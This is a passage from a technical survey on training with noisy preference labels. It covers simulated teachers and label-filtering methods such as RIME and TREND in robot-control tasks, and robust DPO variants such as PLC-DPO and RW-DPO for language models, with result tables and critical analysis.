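The expert reference would take the most time. Two experts who spend five minutes on each of 10,000 pairs need about 1,700 hours, before any discussion. MultiPref already has expert labels, but its experts disagreed so often that it would still need the discussion step. Cho and colleagues have used it for a more limited check on natural disagreement. PLC-DPO's average tie weight was 0.081 on pairs where annotators were unanimous, 0.090 where they diverged and 0.100 where most called a tie. The weights rise in the expected order, but the differences are small, and the check did not involve training on MultiPref's labels or comparing them with a settled expert verdict.

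## What simulated teachers in control tasks show

Testing robust methods on text is expensive because experts have to decide which answer in each pair is better. In simulated robotics, a program can make these comparisons instantly. Researchers write a reward function, such as one that gives a robot points for walking upright, and hide it from the learning agent. The program, called a "teacher", uses this function to compare samples of the agent's behavior in place of a human evaluator. Researchers can add any kind of error to the teacher's answers and measure how much the errors reduce the agent's true reward.

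They call this kind of training preference-based reinforcement learning, and the robot experiments of Christiano and colleagues were an early example. Training repeats two steps:

1. The agent acts in the simulation and learns to earn more of the reward that a reward model predicts.
2. The teacher compares pairs of short clips, often 50 time steps long, and the reward model trains on the labels collected so far.

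The reward model scores every time step, and a clip's score is the sum over its steps. The margin d is the difference between the two clips' scores, and the loss is the usual −log σ(d).

Errors can compound in this loop. If mislabeled comparisons distort the reward model, the agent learns the wrong behavior, and the next clips come from that behavior. Labels are also scarce, with as few as 500 available for a walking task.

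### The B-Pref teacher

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, wrote a simulated teacher with five adjustable flaws, which became the standard test. Given clips A and B, each H steps long, it works as follows:

1. Skipping: if even the better clip earns less than a threshold, the teacher discards the pair.
2. Calling ties: if the clips' total rewards differ by less than a threshold, the label is 50–50.
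3. Random choice and short-sightedness: otherwise, the teacher prefers A with probability σ(β Σ γ^(H−t) [r_A(t) − r_B(t)]), where r(t) is the true reward at step t.
4. Mistakes: with probability ε, the teacher reverses its answer.

The constant β sets how rational the teacher is. With β = 1 the choice follows the Bradley–Terry model, and with β = 0 it is a coin toss. The constant γ sets how much less weight the teacher gives to earlier steps in a clip. At γ = 0.9, the last 10 steps of a 50-step clip carry 65% of the weight. The thresholds for skipping and ties rise as the agent improves. If the agent earns 30 points in an average clip, both thresholds are 3 points.

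When γ = 1 and there are no skips or ties, these rules reduce to the flip likelihood with scores multiplied by β. Of the five flaws, only short-sightedness resembles a systematic error. Even this bias may partly average out, because the same action can appear early in one clip and late in another.

### How much each flaw costs

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms with simulated teachers that had one flaw at a time. The stronger algorithm was PEBBLE, which first lets the agent explore without task reward, then asks for labels on pairs of clips where three reward models disagree. Both algorithms often did badly when the teacher made mistakes or chose randomly. Skipping pairs and declaring ties did little harm, and on a four-legged walking task they worked better than perfect labels. This may be because a perfect teacher picks a winner however small the difference, while a tie trains the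 reward model to rate the clips nearly equal.

Random choice does harm even though the Bradley–Terry loss already accounts for it. The way PEBBLE chooses questions may partly explain this. Lee and colleagues found that asking about uncertain pairs produced more ties, and a teacher that chooses randomly is least informative when the two options are close in value.

B-Pref shows these effects only in graphs, but *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) later gave numbers for PEBBLE. The table gives the true return for the two walking tasks and the success rate for the two robot-arm tasks.

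| Teacher | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
| Calls ties | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
| Skips | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Short-sighted | 763 | 623 | 99.8% | 48% |
| 10% mistakes | 749 | 292 | 93% | 37% |
| 20% mistakes | 490 | 171 | 22% | 20% |
| 30% mistakes | 230 | 125 | 18% | 16% |

The figures for mistakes come from a separate experiment that may have used fewer labels, so the comparison with the other flaws is rough. The Hammer results also vary so much between runs that small differences there mean little. But performance clearly declines on every task as mistakes increase.

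Lost information explains only part of the harm from wrong labels. By the (1 − 2ε)² rule, 10,000 labels with 10% mistakes carry about as much information as 6,400 clean ones, and 20,000 labels with 20% mistakes carry about as much as 7,200. Yet PEBBLE succeeded at Button Press 93% of the time with the first set and 26% with the second. Probably the reward network memorised wrong labels, and the agent then collected clips while following a bad reward.

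### RIME: keep, ignore or reverse

RIME adds a filter to PEBBLE. Each time the reward model trains, RIME computes every label's loss and sorts the labels into three groups:

- It trains normally on labels with a loss below a lower threshold.
- It reverses labels with a loss above 3 ln 10, or about 6.9. The model gives these labels a probability below one in a thousand.
- It leaves out the labels in between, which can return at a later update.

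The upper threshold is fixed, while the lower one moves. Its formula is

−ln ρ + ρ/2 + b·s,

where ρ is the largest loss among the labels used in the previous update, s is the standard deviation of the losses, and b falls from 3 to 1 during training. At the start ρ is infinite, so every label passes. The last term makes the filter more tolerant when losses fluctuate, which often happens when the agent starts doing something new.

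The first two terms come from a short proof. If every correct label has a loss of at most ρ, the model gives each correct label a probability of at least e^(−ρ). It therefore gives each flipped label a probability of at most 1 − e^(−ρ), so the flipped label's loss is at least −ln(1 − e^(−ρ)), which is roughly −ln ρ + ρ/2. With ρ = 0.1, correct labels have losses of at most 0.1 and flipped labels have losses above 2.35. But the two bounds meet at ρ = 0.69, the loss when the model gives both labels a probability of 0.5. The proof therefore separates the groups only if the model already ranks every correctly labeled pair correctly.

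In practice, the lower threshold settled at 0.97 on Walker and 0.71 on Button Press, which correspond to predicted probabilities of 38% and 49%. By the end of training on Button Press, RIME was ignoring almost every label that contradicted the model.

Reversing a label has little direct effect on training. A label qualifies for reversal only if its predicted probability is below 0.1%, so the reversed copy affects the margin with a weight below 0.001. Reversal mainly keeps the model's prediction from changing. With 30% of labels mistaken, adding reversal raised success on Button Press from 51% to 80%, but results varied by about 30 points between the five runs.

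### Why RIME starts with a trained reward model

During PEBBLE's exploration phase, the agent earns an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar states. When labels arrive, an untrained reward model replaces it, and performance drops. RIME softens the change by training the reward model to predict the artificial reward during exploration. Cheng and colleagues argue that this warm start also helps the filter, which needs a reasonable reward model to recognise wrong labels. The argument about the filter is weaker, since how unfamiliar a state is has little to do with which clip is better at the task.

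The warm start and the filter nevertheless work much better together. On Walker with 30% mistakes, PEBBLE scored 431. The warm start alone raised the score to 483, the filter alone raised it to 457, and the two together raised it to 741.

Cheng and colleagues also added simpler remedies to PEBBLE. One was the mean absolute error, which is the same as the sigmoid loss. The table shows results at a 30% mistake rate.

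| Method | Walker | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 22% | 9% |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 28% | 4% |
| Sigmoid loss | 453 | 71% | 18% |
| Dropping the highest losses | 572 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME without warm start | 457 | 65% | – |
| RIME | 741 | 80% | 59% |

Smoothing had almost no effect, as Lee and colleagues had also found. Dropping the comparisons with the highest losses worked better than RIME without its warm start, although the test favored dropping because its 30% limit matched the true error rate. Much of RIME's lead may therefore come from the warm start, which the simpler remedies did not have.

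Averaged over error rates from 10 to 30%, RIME did better than PEBBLE on five of six tasks and equally well on the sixth, a running task. But RIME needs enough labels. On Hammer, with 20,000 labels and 30% of them wrong, RIME succeeded 2% of the time and PEBBLE 16%.

RIME's score on Walker fell from 647 when 35% of the labels were wrong to 498 at 40% and 164 at 45%. Ten times as many labels raised the last two scores only to 555 and 313. At 50%, the labels contain no information, and RIME scored 217 with the larger number of labels.

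### TREND: three models and a few demonstrations

A model that selects its own training data can reinforce its own errors. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three reward models that select data for one another. The first ranks a batch of labels by loss, and the second trains on the 60% with the lowest losses. The second selects for the third in the same way, and the third for the first. The models start from different random weights and receive the data in different orders, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes.

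Keeping 60% of the labels suits a 40% error rate, the highest tested. At a 20% error rate, keeping 60% means discarding at least a quarter of the correct labels.

TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations of each task. The agent first learns to imitate them, which replaces PEBBLE's exploration phase. Demonstrations then make up half of each training batch, later falling to a quarter, so part of the agent's training never depends on the labels.

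When 40% of the labels were wrong, TREND succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three robot-arm tasks in the study. PEBBLE and RIME did much worse, even with the same demonstrations. On Button Press, PEBBLE failed completely, the three-model selection alone reached about 40% success, and adding one demonstration raised this to about 90%. On Hammer, about 80% of the labels the models selected were correct, compared with 60% of all labels. Letting each model select its own data worked less well, but was still better than no selection.

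Huang and colleagues repeated the test with labels that Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, produced from images of the robot. On a drawer-opening task, 36.4% of the labels were wrong. TREND still reached about 90% success, compared with about 40% for a method that had the same demonstration but no filter. On the other two tasks, up to half of Gemini's labels were wrong, and both methods performed poorly.

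### Errors that depend on the clips

RIME and TREND mostly faced random flips. In January 2026, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME with teachers whose errors depend on what the clips contain. They started from perfect labels and reversed 10, 20, 30 or 40% of them, choosing the pairs by different rules:

- Feature size: reverse pairs that differ greatly in some feature, such as the force on the robot's joints. The idea is that violent movements confuse an observer.
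- Similarity: reverse pairs of similar clips. One version measures the distance between the raw clips, and another between compressed versions produced by a neural network.
- Margin: reverse the pairs to which the current reward model gives the most similar scores.
- Hybrid: combine the margin with either of the other rules.

The experiments used three walking or running tasks and three robot-arm tasks, with five runs per setting. The table gives RIME's true return when 30% of labels were wrong. The tasks have different scales, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

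| Errors | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped | Sweep Into | Hammer | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 363 | 473 | 313 | 1,718 | 2,391 | 2,782 |
| Feature size | 625 | 440 | 216 | 3,897 | 1,477 | 3,477 |
| Similarity (raw clips) | 517 | 381 | 214 | 197 | 851 | 1,306 |
| Margin | 498 | 182 | 195 | 1,618 | 860 | 865 |
| Similarity and margin | 369 | 295 | 156 | 385 | 821 | 1,124 |

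Across all error rates and rules, including an adversarial rule designed to evade RIME's filter, structured errors did more harm than random ones in 65 of 96 comparisons on the walking and running tasks and 49 of 60 on the robot-arm tasks. Structured errors were worse in 30 of 32 comparisons on HalfCheetah but only 11 of 32 on Walker, where even the adversarial rule did less harm than random flips. These counts overstate the strength of the evidence because up to eight comparisons share each random-flip result, which averages just five variable runs.

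The filter's thresholds help explain why margin errors are hard to catch. When the model gives two clips nearly equal scores, either label has a loss of about 0.69. That is below the thresholds of 0.71 and 0.97 at which RIME settled in its original tests, so the wrong labels pass. Errors based on feature size are often easier to catch. Clips that differ greatly in joint force probably also differ in quality, so a reversed label strongly contradicts the model's prediction.

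The margin rule also makes the simulated teacher wrong every time on close calls, while a person who can't tell two clips apart will guess and be right about half the time. The rule depends on the reward model's current scores, which no human teacher would know.

### Did denoising fail?

Li and colleagues conclude that methods without denoising outperform RIME in most settings with structured errors. They compared RIME with the best of three such methods, and it did not come first in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. But if all four methods were equally good, RIME would not come first 75% of the time by chance.

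A comparison with PEBBLE alone is fairer, because RIME is PEBBLE with a filter and a warm start. In Li and colleagues' results, RIME had the higher average in this share of settings:

| Tasks | Random errors | Structured errors |
|---|---|---|
| Walking and running | 8 of 12 | 54 of 84 |
| Robot arm | 12 of 12 | 39 of 48 |

RIME kept most of its advantage. Its clearest failure was on HalfCheetah, where PEBBLE won at every error rate under both the margin rule and the hybrid of margin and raw similarity. With 40% of labels wrong, RIME scored 2 under the margin rule and 0 under the hybrid, while PEBBLE scored 188 and 280.

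Li and colleagues' new runs also cast doubt on an older result. On Walker with 30% random flips, Cheng and colleagues had reported scores of 741 for RIME and 431 for PEBBLE. Li and colleagues got 363 for RIME and 535 for PEBBLE, so the advantage of RIME's filter disappeared even with the random errors it was designed for.

Structured errors can also do much less harm than random ones. Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model, Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, as the teacher in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. The model gave the wrong label 45.8% of the time, mostly when comparing nearly identical images. The agent still learned, reaching a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels were flipped at random. In a harder soccer task, the agent did not succeed with any version of the teacher.

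For the dispute over random and structured errors, this means the error rate alone predicts little about the harm to training. Nearly half the labels can be wrong without much harm if the errors fall on pairs that hardly matter, but a smaller share can ruin training if the teacher is consistently wrong in one region. Random flips don't test the worst case, and on HalfCheetah they would not have revealed that the filter could do far worse than no filter.

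Knowing what kind of errors the teacher makes helps. Li and colleagues tested this in a further experiment on Walker, assuming that the developer knew the teacher erred on similar clips and how often. Leaving out the most similar pairs then consistently outperformed RIME. Real developers rarely know this much, but they could learn some of it by checking a sample of labels.

### How far the programs resemble people

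Lee and colleagues acknowledge that any one flaw in B-Pref may not model a real person, and suggest combining several. A teacher with several flaws is more lifelike, but its results are harder to interpret because ties and skips can help while mistakes hurt. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) compares a perfect teacher with one noisy condition, called "B-Pref noise". Under noise, the method's average satisfaction score for 12 simulated users fell from 0.51 to 0.39 on one task and rose slightly on the other three. With only one noisy condition, a reader can't tell whether each flaw was harmless or their effects canceled out.

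Cheng and colleagues also had five students with no background in robotics teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The students knew only the goal, and the researchers shuffled clips from RIME and PEBBLE so that the students couldn't tell which program they were judging. Nearly 40% of the students' labels contradicted a reward function that experts had written. RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 labels, while PEBBLE did much worse.

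Random flips are unlikely to explain this result. At a 40% flip rate, 100 labels are about as useful as four clean ones, which is surely too few to teach a backflip. The students probably disagreed with the reward function mostly on close pairs, or cared about something it left out. In either case, their labels were better than the 40% error rate suggests.

RIME's filter had mixed results on larger human datasets. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted the filter to fixed sets of human labels and compared it with a similar reward model that had no filter. On six walking and running tasks with labels from 100 crowd workers, the filter raised the average score from 60.7 to 67.3. On five robot-arm tasks with ten annotators, the success rate was 62.5% with the filter and 62.7% without it. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the filter removed honest labels on ambiguous pairs, although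 the differences on individual tasks were small, with the filter ahead on some and behind on others.

The paper's own method, PrefMoE, scored about 84 on the walking and running tasks. It processes each clip as a whole instead of scoring each step separately. It has four expert networks that evaluate clips differently, and another network sets the weight each expert gets. Much of the lead over RIME comes from processing whole clips, since the same model with a single expert already scored 77.4.

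PrefMoE also performed well when the researchers flipped more labels at random. Its score fell by about 3.4 points for each additional 10% of flips, compared with 6.8 for the single-expert model and 2.5 for RIME. RIME overtook the single-expert model at 20% added flips and led it by 59.8 to 57.0 at 30%, but PrefMoE stayed well ahead of both. Yuan and colleagues did not test TREND, so it is unclear whether PrefMoE or TREND is stronger.

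Yuan and colleagues also varied the number of annotators, drawing labels for a fixed number of comparisons from 10, 25, 50 or 100 people. With 10 people, a model with one expert did about as well as PrefMoE with four. As the group grew, the single-expert model got much worse, while PrefMoE hardly changed. This fits the view that people judge by different standards. The B-Pref teacher cannot reproduce such differences because all its answers come from one reward function.

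## How much flipped labels harm a language model and how much correction recovers

In simulated control tasks, a bad reward model leads the agent to collect worse data. A language model trained with DPO normally doesn't have this problem, because its set of comparisons is fixed. Random label flips do little harm at low rates, but the harm grows quickly as the rate approaches one half.

### How the harm grows

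Gao and colleagues measured this in 2024 with a language model of 770 million parameters, on summarising Reddit posts and on dialogue. A larger reward model, which they called "gold", defined the better output in every pair. They produced wrong labels in three ways:

- Random: reverse each label with the same probability.
- Stochastic: choose the better output with probability σ(Δ/γ), where Δ is the gold score difference and a larger γ means more errors.
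- Gaussian: add a random error to each output's gold score and choose the higher total, as an imperfect reward model might.

Each noise process was adjusted to produce the same share of wrong labels. Models were then trained with DPO and scored by their win rate against the model before preference training. Below a noise rate of 30%, a ten-point increase in noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45%, but at 50% it made the model worse.

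The factor (1 − 2ε)² helps explain the acceleration. Raising the flip rate from 0 to 10% leaves 64% of the information in the data, while raising it from 30% to 40% leaves only 25% of what remained at 30%.

At equal noise rates, the three types of noise did about the same harm, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the harm depends on the rate rather than the type. But under all three types, most labels still favor the better output on average. The conclusion therefore doesn't extend to systematic errors, which can make most labels favor the worse one.

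Stronger regularization didn't help. A larger β sometimes made results worse, which makes sense because random flips already keep the model close to its starting point. More dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, clearly made them worse.

The researchers filtered the data to keep only pairs for which the gold scores implied at least an 80% preference, which removed more than half of the data. This improved results under stochastic and Gaussian noise, whose errors fall mostly on close pairs, but not under random flips. The filter relied on the gold reward model, which a real developer doesn't have.

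Reward models seem to tolerate moderate noise too. When Afsharrad and colleagues corrupted 25% of the labels at random, a reward model with 8 billion parameters still scored 80.4% on RewardBench, close to its score without added noise. They apparently replaced the labels with random ones, about half of which would be right by chance, so the share of reversed preferences was probably nearer one in eight.

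### Which datasets tolerate flips

Im and Li work out what makes a dataset robust. In their theory, two groups of prompts call for opposite answers, and each group clusters around its own direction in the model's internal features. They study training that stops after a limited number of steps, as fine-tuning usually does. If the clusters are far enough apart, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly stays close to zero as long as the flip rate is below

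1/2 − C × [(2 + γ)/γ] × √(log N / N),

where N is the number of comparisons, γ measures how tight the clusters are, and C is a constant. With tight clusters and plenty of data, the model can tolerate flip rates close to one half. With loose clusters, the number of comparisons needed grows at least as fast as 1/[γ²(1 − 2ε)²], apart from logarithmic factors.

They tested this on Llama models, using statements that express traits such as a desire to remove safety precautions. A model stayed accurate at higher flip rates when its features separated the two kinds of statement more widely. For the safety-precautions trait, separation was 3.3 for a model with 3 billion parameters, 5.1 for one with 8 billion, and 7.2 for an instruction-tuned version of the larger model, and robustness increased in the same order. However, the theory covers a much simpler task than writing, because every comparison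 is between the same two responses.

Im and Li also expect the theorem to hold when each label has its own flip probability, with ε as the average. That can fail if the probabilities depend on the content. Suppose that the two groups' average features have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and that 40% of labels flip in the first group and none in the second. The first training step then moves the first group's margins in proportion to

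(1 − 2 × 0.4) − 0.5 = −0.3,

so the model starts by ranking that group wrongly. If 20% of labels flipped in both groups, the average rate would be the same but the figure would be 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.3.

### Whether more data makes up for noise

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studied how the benefit of a reward model grows with M, the number of training comparisons. A reward model with 70 billion parameters labeled the comparisons, and much smaller reward models were trained on 600 to 300,000 of them. Each small model then picked the best of N answers to each new prompt, and the large model scored its picks. At the best N, the improvement closely followed a + b√(log M), where a and b are fitted constants.

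This form arises because the best of n random draws from a bell curve exceeds the average by about √(2 log n) standard deviations, and M comparisons provide information about at most 2M outputs. The upper limit on the improvement is the same for noisy and perfect labels.

The researchers added noise by drawing labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which made 33.6% of them differ from the noiseless labels. The trend persisted, but the fit was slightly looser. For the smallest model, the curve explained 95.1% of the variation, compared with 99.2% without noise. But the fit doesn't measure how much the noise reduced quality, because a curve with newly fitted constants can have the same shape at a lower level. The result also may not apply to random flips, because ordinary training accounts for Bradley–Terry errors but not for them.

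Still, the formula gives a rough estimate of how much random flips harm the model, assuming that their only effect is to multiply the effective number of comparisons by (1 − 2ε)². The last column gives the loss as a share of the improvement from increasing the number of clean comparisons from 600 to 300,000.

| Flip rate | Effective comparisons out of 300,000 | Improvement lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 192,000 | 6% |
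| 20% | 108,000 | 14% |
| 30% | 48,000 | 26% |
| 40% | 12,000 | 48% |
| 45% | 3,000 | 71% |

The losses accelerate much as they did for Gao and colleagues. The same formula implies that gains from extra data come slowly, since the last doubling, from 150,000 to 300,000, provides only about a tenth of the improvement.

### PLC-DPO across 57 combinations

Cho and colleagues, who developed PLC-DPO, ran the broadest comparison of robust methods. PLC-DPO mixes forward, reversed and tie losses. The team trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four datasets, without adding flips, and tested them on up to seven sets of prompts, for 57 combinations in total. The table shows win rates against DPO trained on the same data, so 50% means no improvement.

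| Method | Mean of 57 | Worst of 57 | UltraFeedback | HH-Golden | Nectar | ORPO-mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "rDPO" | 55.5% | 36.9% | 45.4% | 78.9% | 49.2% | 48.1% |
| RE-PO | 49.2% | 36.5% | 48.0% | 50.4% | 49.9% | 48.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 50.3% | 37.6% | 50.2% | 52.7% | 48.5% | 49.2% |
| γ-PO | 49.7% | 42.5% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 48.7% | 48.9% |
| ROPO | 46.7% | 12.7% | 59.6% | 39.0% | 34.6% | 48.9% |
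| PLC-DPO | 60.5% | 41.2% | 60.7% | 74.3% | 50.6% | 50.2% |

We put "rDPO" in quotation marks because Cho and colleagues cite a similarly named method for this baseline, which corrects DPO for length. The figures may therefore not measure the noise correction of Chowdhury and colleagues.

PLC-DPO has the best average, but nearly all of its advantage comes from two datasets. It matches DPO on Nectar and ORPO-mix. Its largest gain is on HH-Golden, a version of Anthropic's dialogue data with better preferred answers. Most of HH-Golden's labels are presumably right, so the 74% win rate there probably does not come from correcting flipped labels. Without HH-Golden, PLC-DPO's average falls to 55.6%.

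In their main test with injected noise, Cho and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and compared its answers on the 80 Vicuna prompts with those of a model trained with DPO on the original labels.

| Method | 5% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "rDPO" | 49.4% | 46.9% | 35.0% | 26.9% |
| γ-PO | 51.9% | 48.8% | 43.8% | 31.3% |
| Dr. DPO | 51.3% | 46.3% | 43.1% | 33.8% |
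| RE-PO | 46.9% | 48.1% | 40.6% | 38.8% |
| ROPO | 55.6% | 55.0% | 65.0% | 56.9% |
| PLC-DPO | 66.9% | 65.6% | 71.3% | 61.9% |

With 80 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 5.5 points, not counting differences between training runs. The gap between PLC-DPO and most other methods is too large to be explained by this error. Two methods score higher with 20% of labels flipped than with 10%, but this is probably chance, since more wrong labels should not help.

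### RW-DPO against the same rival

Luo and colleagues reused this benchmark to test RW-DPO, which gives each comparison its own reliability. They trained the same small model on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons for two passes, with three random seeds, and evaluated it on 2,000 prompts. The win rates are against DPO trained on unflipped labels. The last column gives accuracy in ranking held-out pairs with unflipped labels, averaged over the three flip rates.

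| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | Mean with flips | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% | 40.7% | 65.2% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% | 45.3% | 64.6% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% | 54.0% | 62.4% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% | 54.1% | 63.0% |

rDPO, which corrects for label noise, and cDPO, which smooths the labels, were both given the true flip rate. At a 10% flip rate, rDPO recovered 3.5 of the 4.1 points that DPO lost. It recovered 4.9 of 8.3 points at 20%, and only 5.5 of 15.5 at 30%. cDPO lost more points than DPO at every rate, as expected, because smoothing further shrinks preferences that the flips have already shrunk.

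With 30% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO both beat DPO trained on the original labels, but their apparent robustness to flips appeared only in the second pass of training. After a single pass, RW-DPO's win rate against the same opponent fell from 48.8% with no flips to 31.6% with 30% flipped, and PLC-DPO's fell from 48.5% to 32.6%.

### Did the corrections undo flips?

These win rates are puzzling given the detection statistics. At the rates Luo and colleagues report, if 2,000 of 10,000 pairs had flipped labels, RW-DPO would flag about 610 of the flipped pairs and about 910 unflipped ones. The other 1,390 flipped pairs would keep their full weight, so 16% of the unflagged labels would still be wrong.

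By the (1 − 2ε)² rule, dropping every flagged pair raises the value of the data from about 3,600 clean labels to about 3,840, and weighting the flagged pairs optimally raises it to about 3,900. That 8% gain seems far too small to raise the win rate from DPO's 41.7% to 53.7%. The rule may understate the benefit, because flagged labels contradict the model and therefore affect training most. Some of the 910 may also have been wrong from the start.

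PLC-DPO's advantage over DPO is harder to explain. It shifted about 11% of the weight to reversed labels, compared with 3 to 5% for RW-DPO, but in the final model it was no better than chance at targeting flipped pairs. Both methods also beat DPO when no flips had been injected.

A test with ties supports the same conclusion. Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the training pairs with pairs of equally rated answers, which have no correct direction to restore. PLC-DPO's lead over DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. But PLC-DPO barely distinguished the ties from other pairs. When trained on the original data, it gave the inserted ties an average tie weight of 0.094, compared with 0.084 for other pairs.

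One possible explanation is that these methods let the language model move further from its reference model. Random flips shrink DPO's margins but mostly preserve the ranking of outputs. This fits the results of Luo and colleagues, where a 30% flip rate lowered DPO's win rate by 15.5 points but its ranking accuracy by only 1.4 points, from 66.7% to 65.3%. Methods that weaken or reverse contradicting labels remove some of the resistance to large margins, while cDPO adds to it. In the table, the order of the methods by win rate is almost exactly the reverse of their order by accuracy.

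DPO may simply have needed a lower β or more training, especially with flipped labels, and neither team tuned β for each method. The speed of training is also consistent with this explanation. With no flips, one pass of PLC-DPO was nearly as good as two passes of DPO, with a win rate of 48.5% against it, and the second pass reduced PLC-DPO's lead over DPO from 10.7 points to 3.8.

The gap between accuracy and win rate may also explain why studies disagree about cDPO. When Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO with label flips that depended on the outputs, they found cDPO moderately resilient and DPO among the most fragile methods. Much of their evidence is ranking accuracy, and cDPO came first on that measure in Luo and colleagues' experiments.

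There is some evidence that PLC-DPO helps specifically with label noise. On Nectar, its average win rate against DPO trained on the same labels was 50.0% with no flips, 56.5% at a 20% flip rate and 72.3% at 30%. On ORPO-mix, it rose from 50.9% to 69.5%. A method that improved training in general should also have won on the original labels. But flips also weaken DPO's training, so PLC-DPO could gain simply by changing the model more than DPO does.

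Tuning DPO's β and training length at each flip rate would help separate the explanations, as would running PLC-DPO with its correction weights shuffled among the pairs. If the shuffled version did equally well, finding the flipped labels could not be the reason for PLC-DPO's success.

### Seeds, settings and judges

Broader comparisons are a reason to be cautious about any new loss. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) reports that after tuning, the alternatives to DPO performed similarly to it or worse. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), none of 20 variants was significantly better than plain DPO with five seeds each. But that test could easily miss real gains, because DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points and the correction for 20 comparisons was strict. A variant would have needed a lead of roughly six points to count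 as significant. Neither paper tested how well each loss handles flipped labels.

The random seed strongly affects results on small benchmarks. Cho and colleagues trained DPO with three seeds and compared every run with the first. The average win rate on Vicuna was 41.3%. If the first run counts as 50% against itself, the other two averaged only 37%, although only the seed differed. Over the same three seeds, PLC-DPO averaged 66.3% on Vicuna and ROPO 58.5%. On the 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts, ROPO was slightly ahead of PLC-DPO, at 55.8% to 54.8%.

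PLC-DPO's settings also affect its results. In 24 runs that each changed one setting, the average win rate ranged from 52.9% to 64.4%. All 24 beat DPO, which suggests that the improvement doesn't depend on one particular choice of settings. But the range is wider than PLC-DPO's lead over ROPO on UltraFeedback, so tuning could change which of the two scores higher.

Both teams relied mainly on the same judge, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2, so their results are not independent. Cho and colleagues checked it against Claude Sonnet 4.6, using answers from a 7-billion-parameter model. On the Vicuna prompts, Skywork gave PLC-DPO a win rate of 76.9% over DPO, while Claude gave it 61.3%. PLC-DPO still beat DPO with Claude as judge, but its lead over an even 50% was less than half as large. On 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts, Claude put PLC-DPO at 56.8% and ROPO at 56.5%.

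The language models trained in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters. Im and Li's results suggest that random flips would harm stronger models less, because those models separate good answers from bad ones more clearly, so a correction would have less to recover. But larger models can also memorise individual wrong labels more easily, a risk that a theory of short training runs does not cover.
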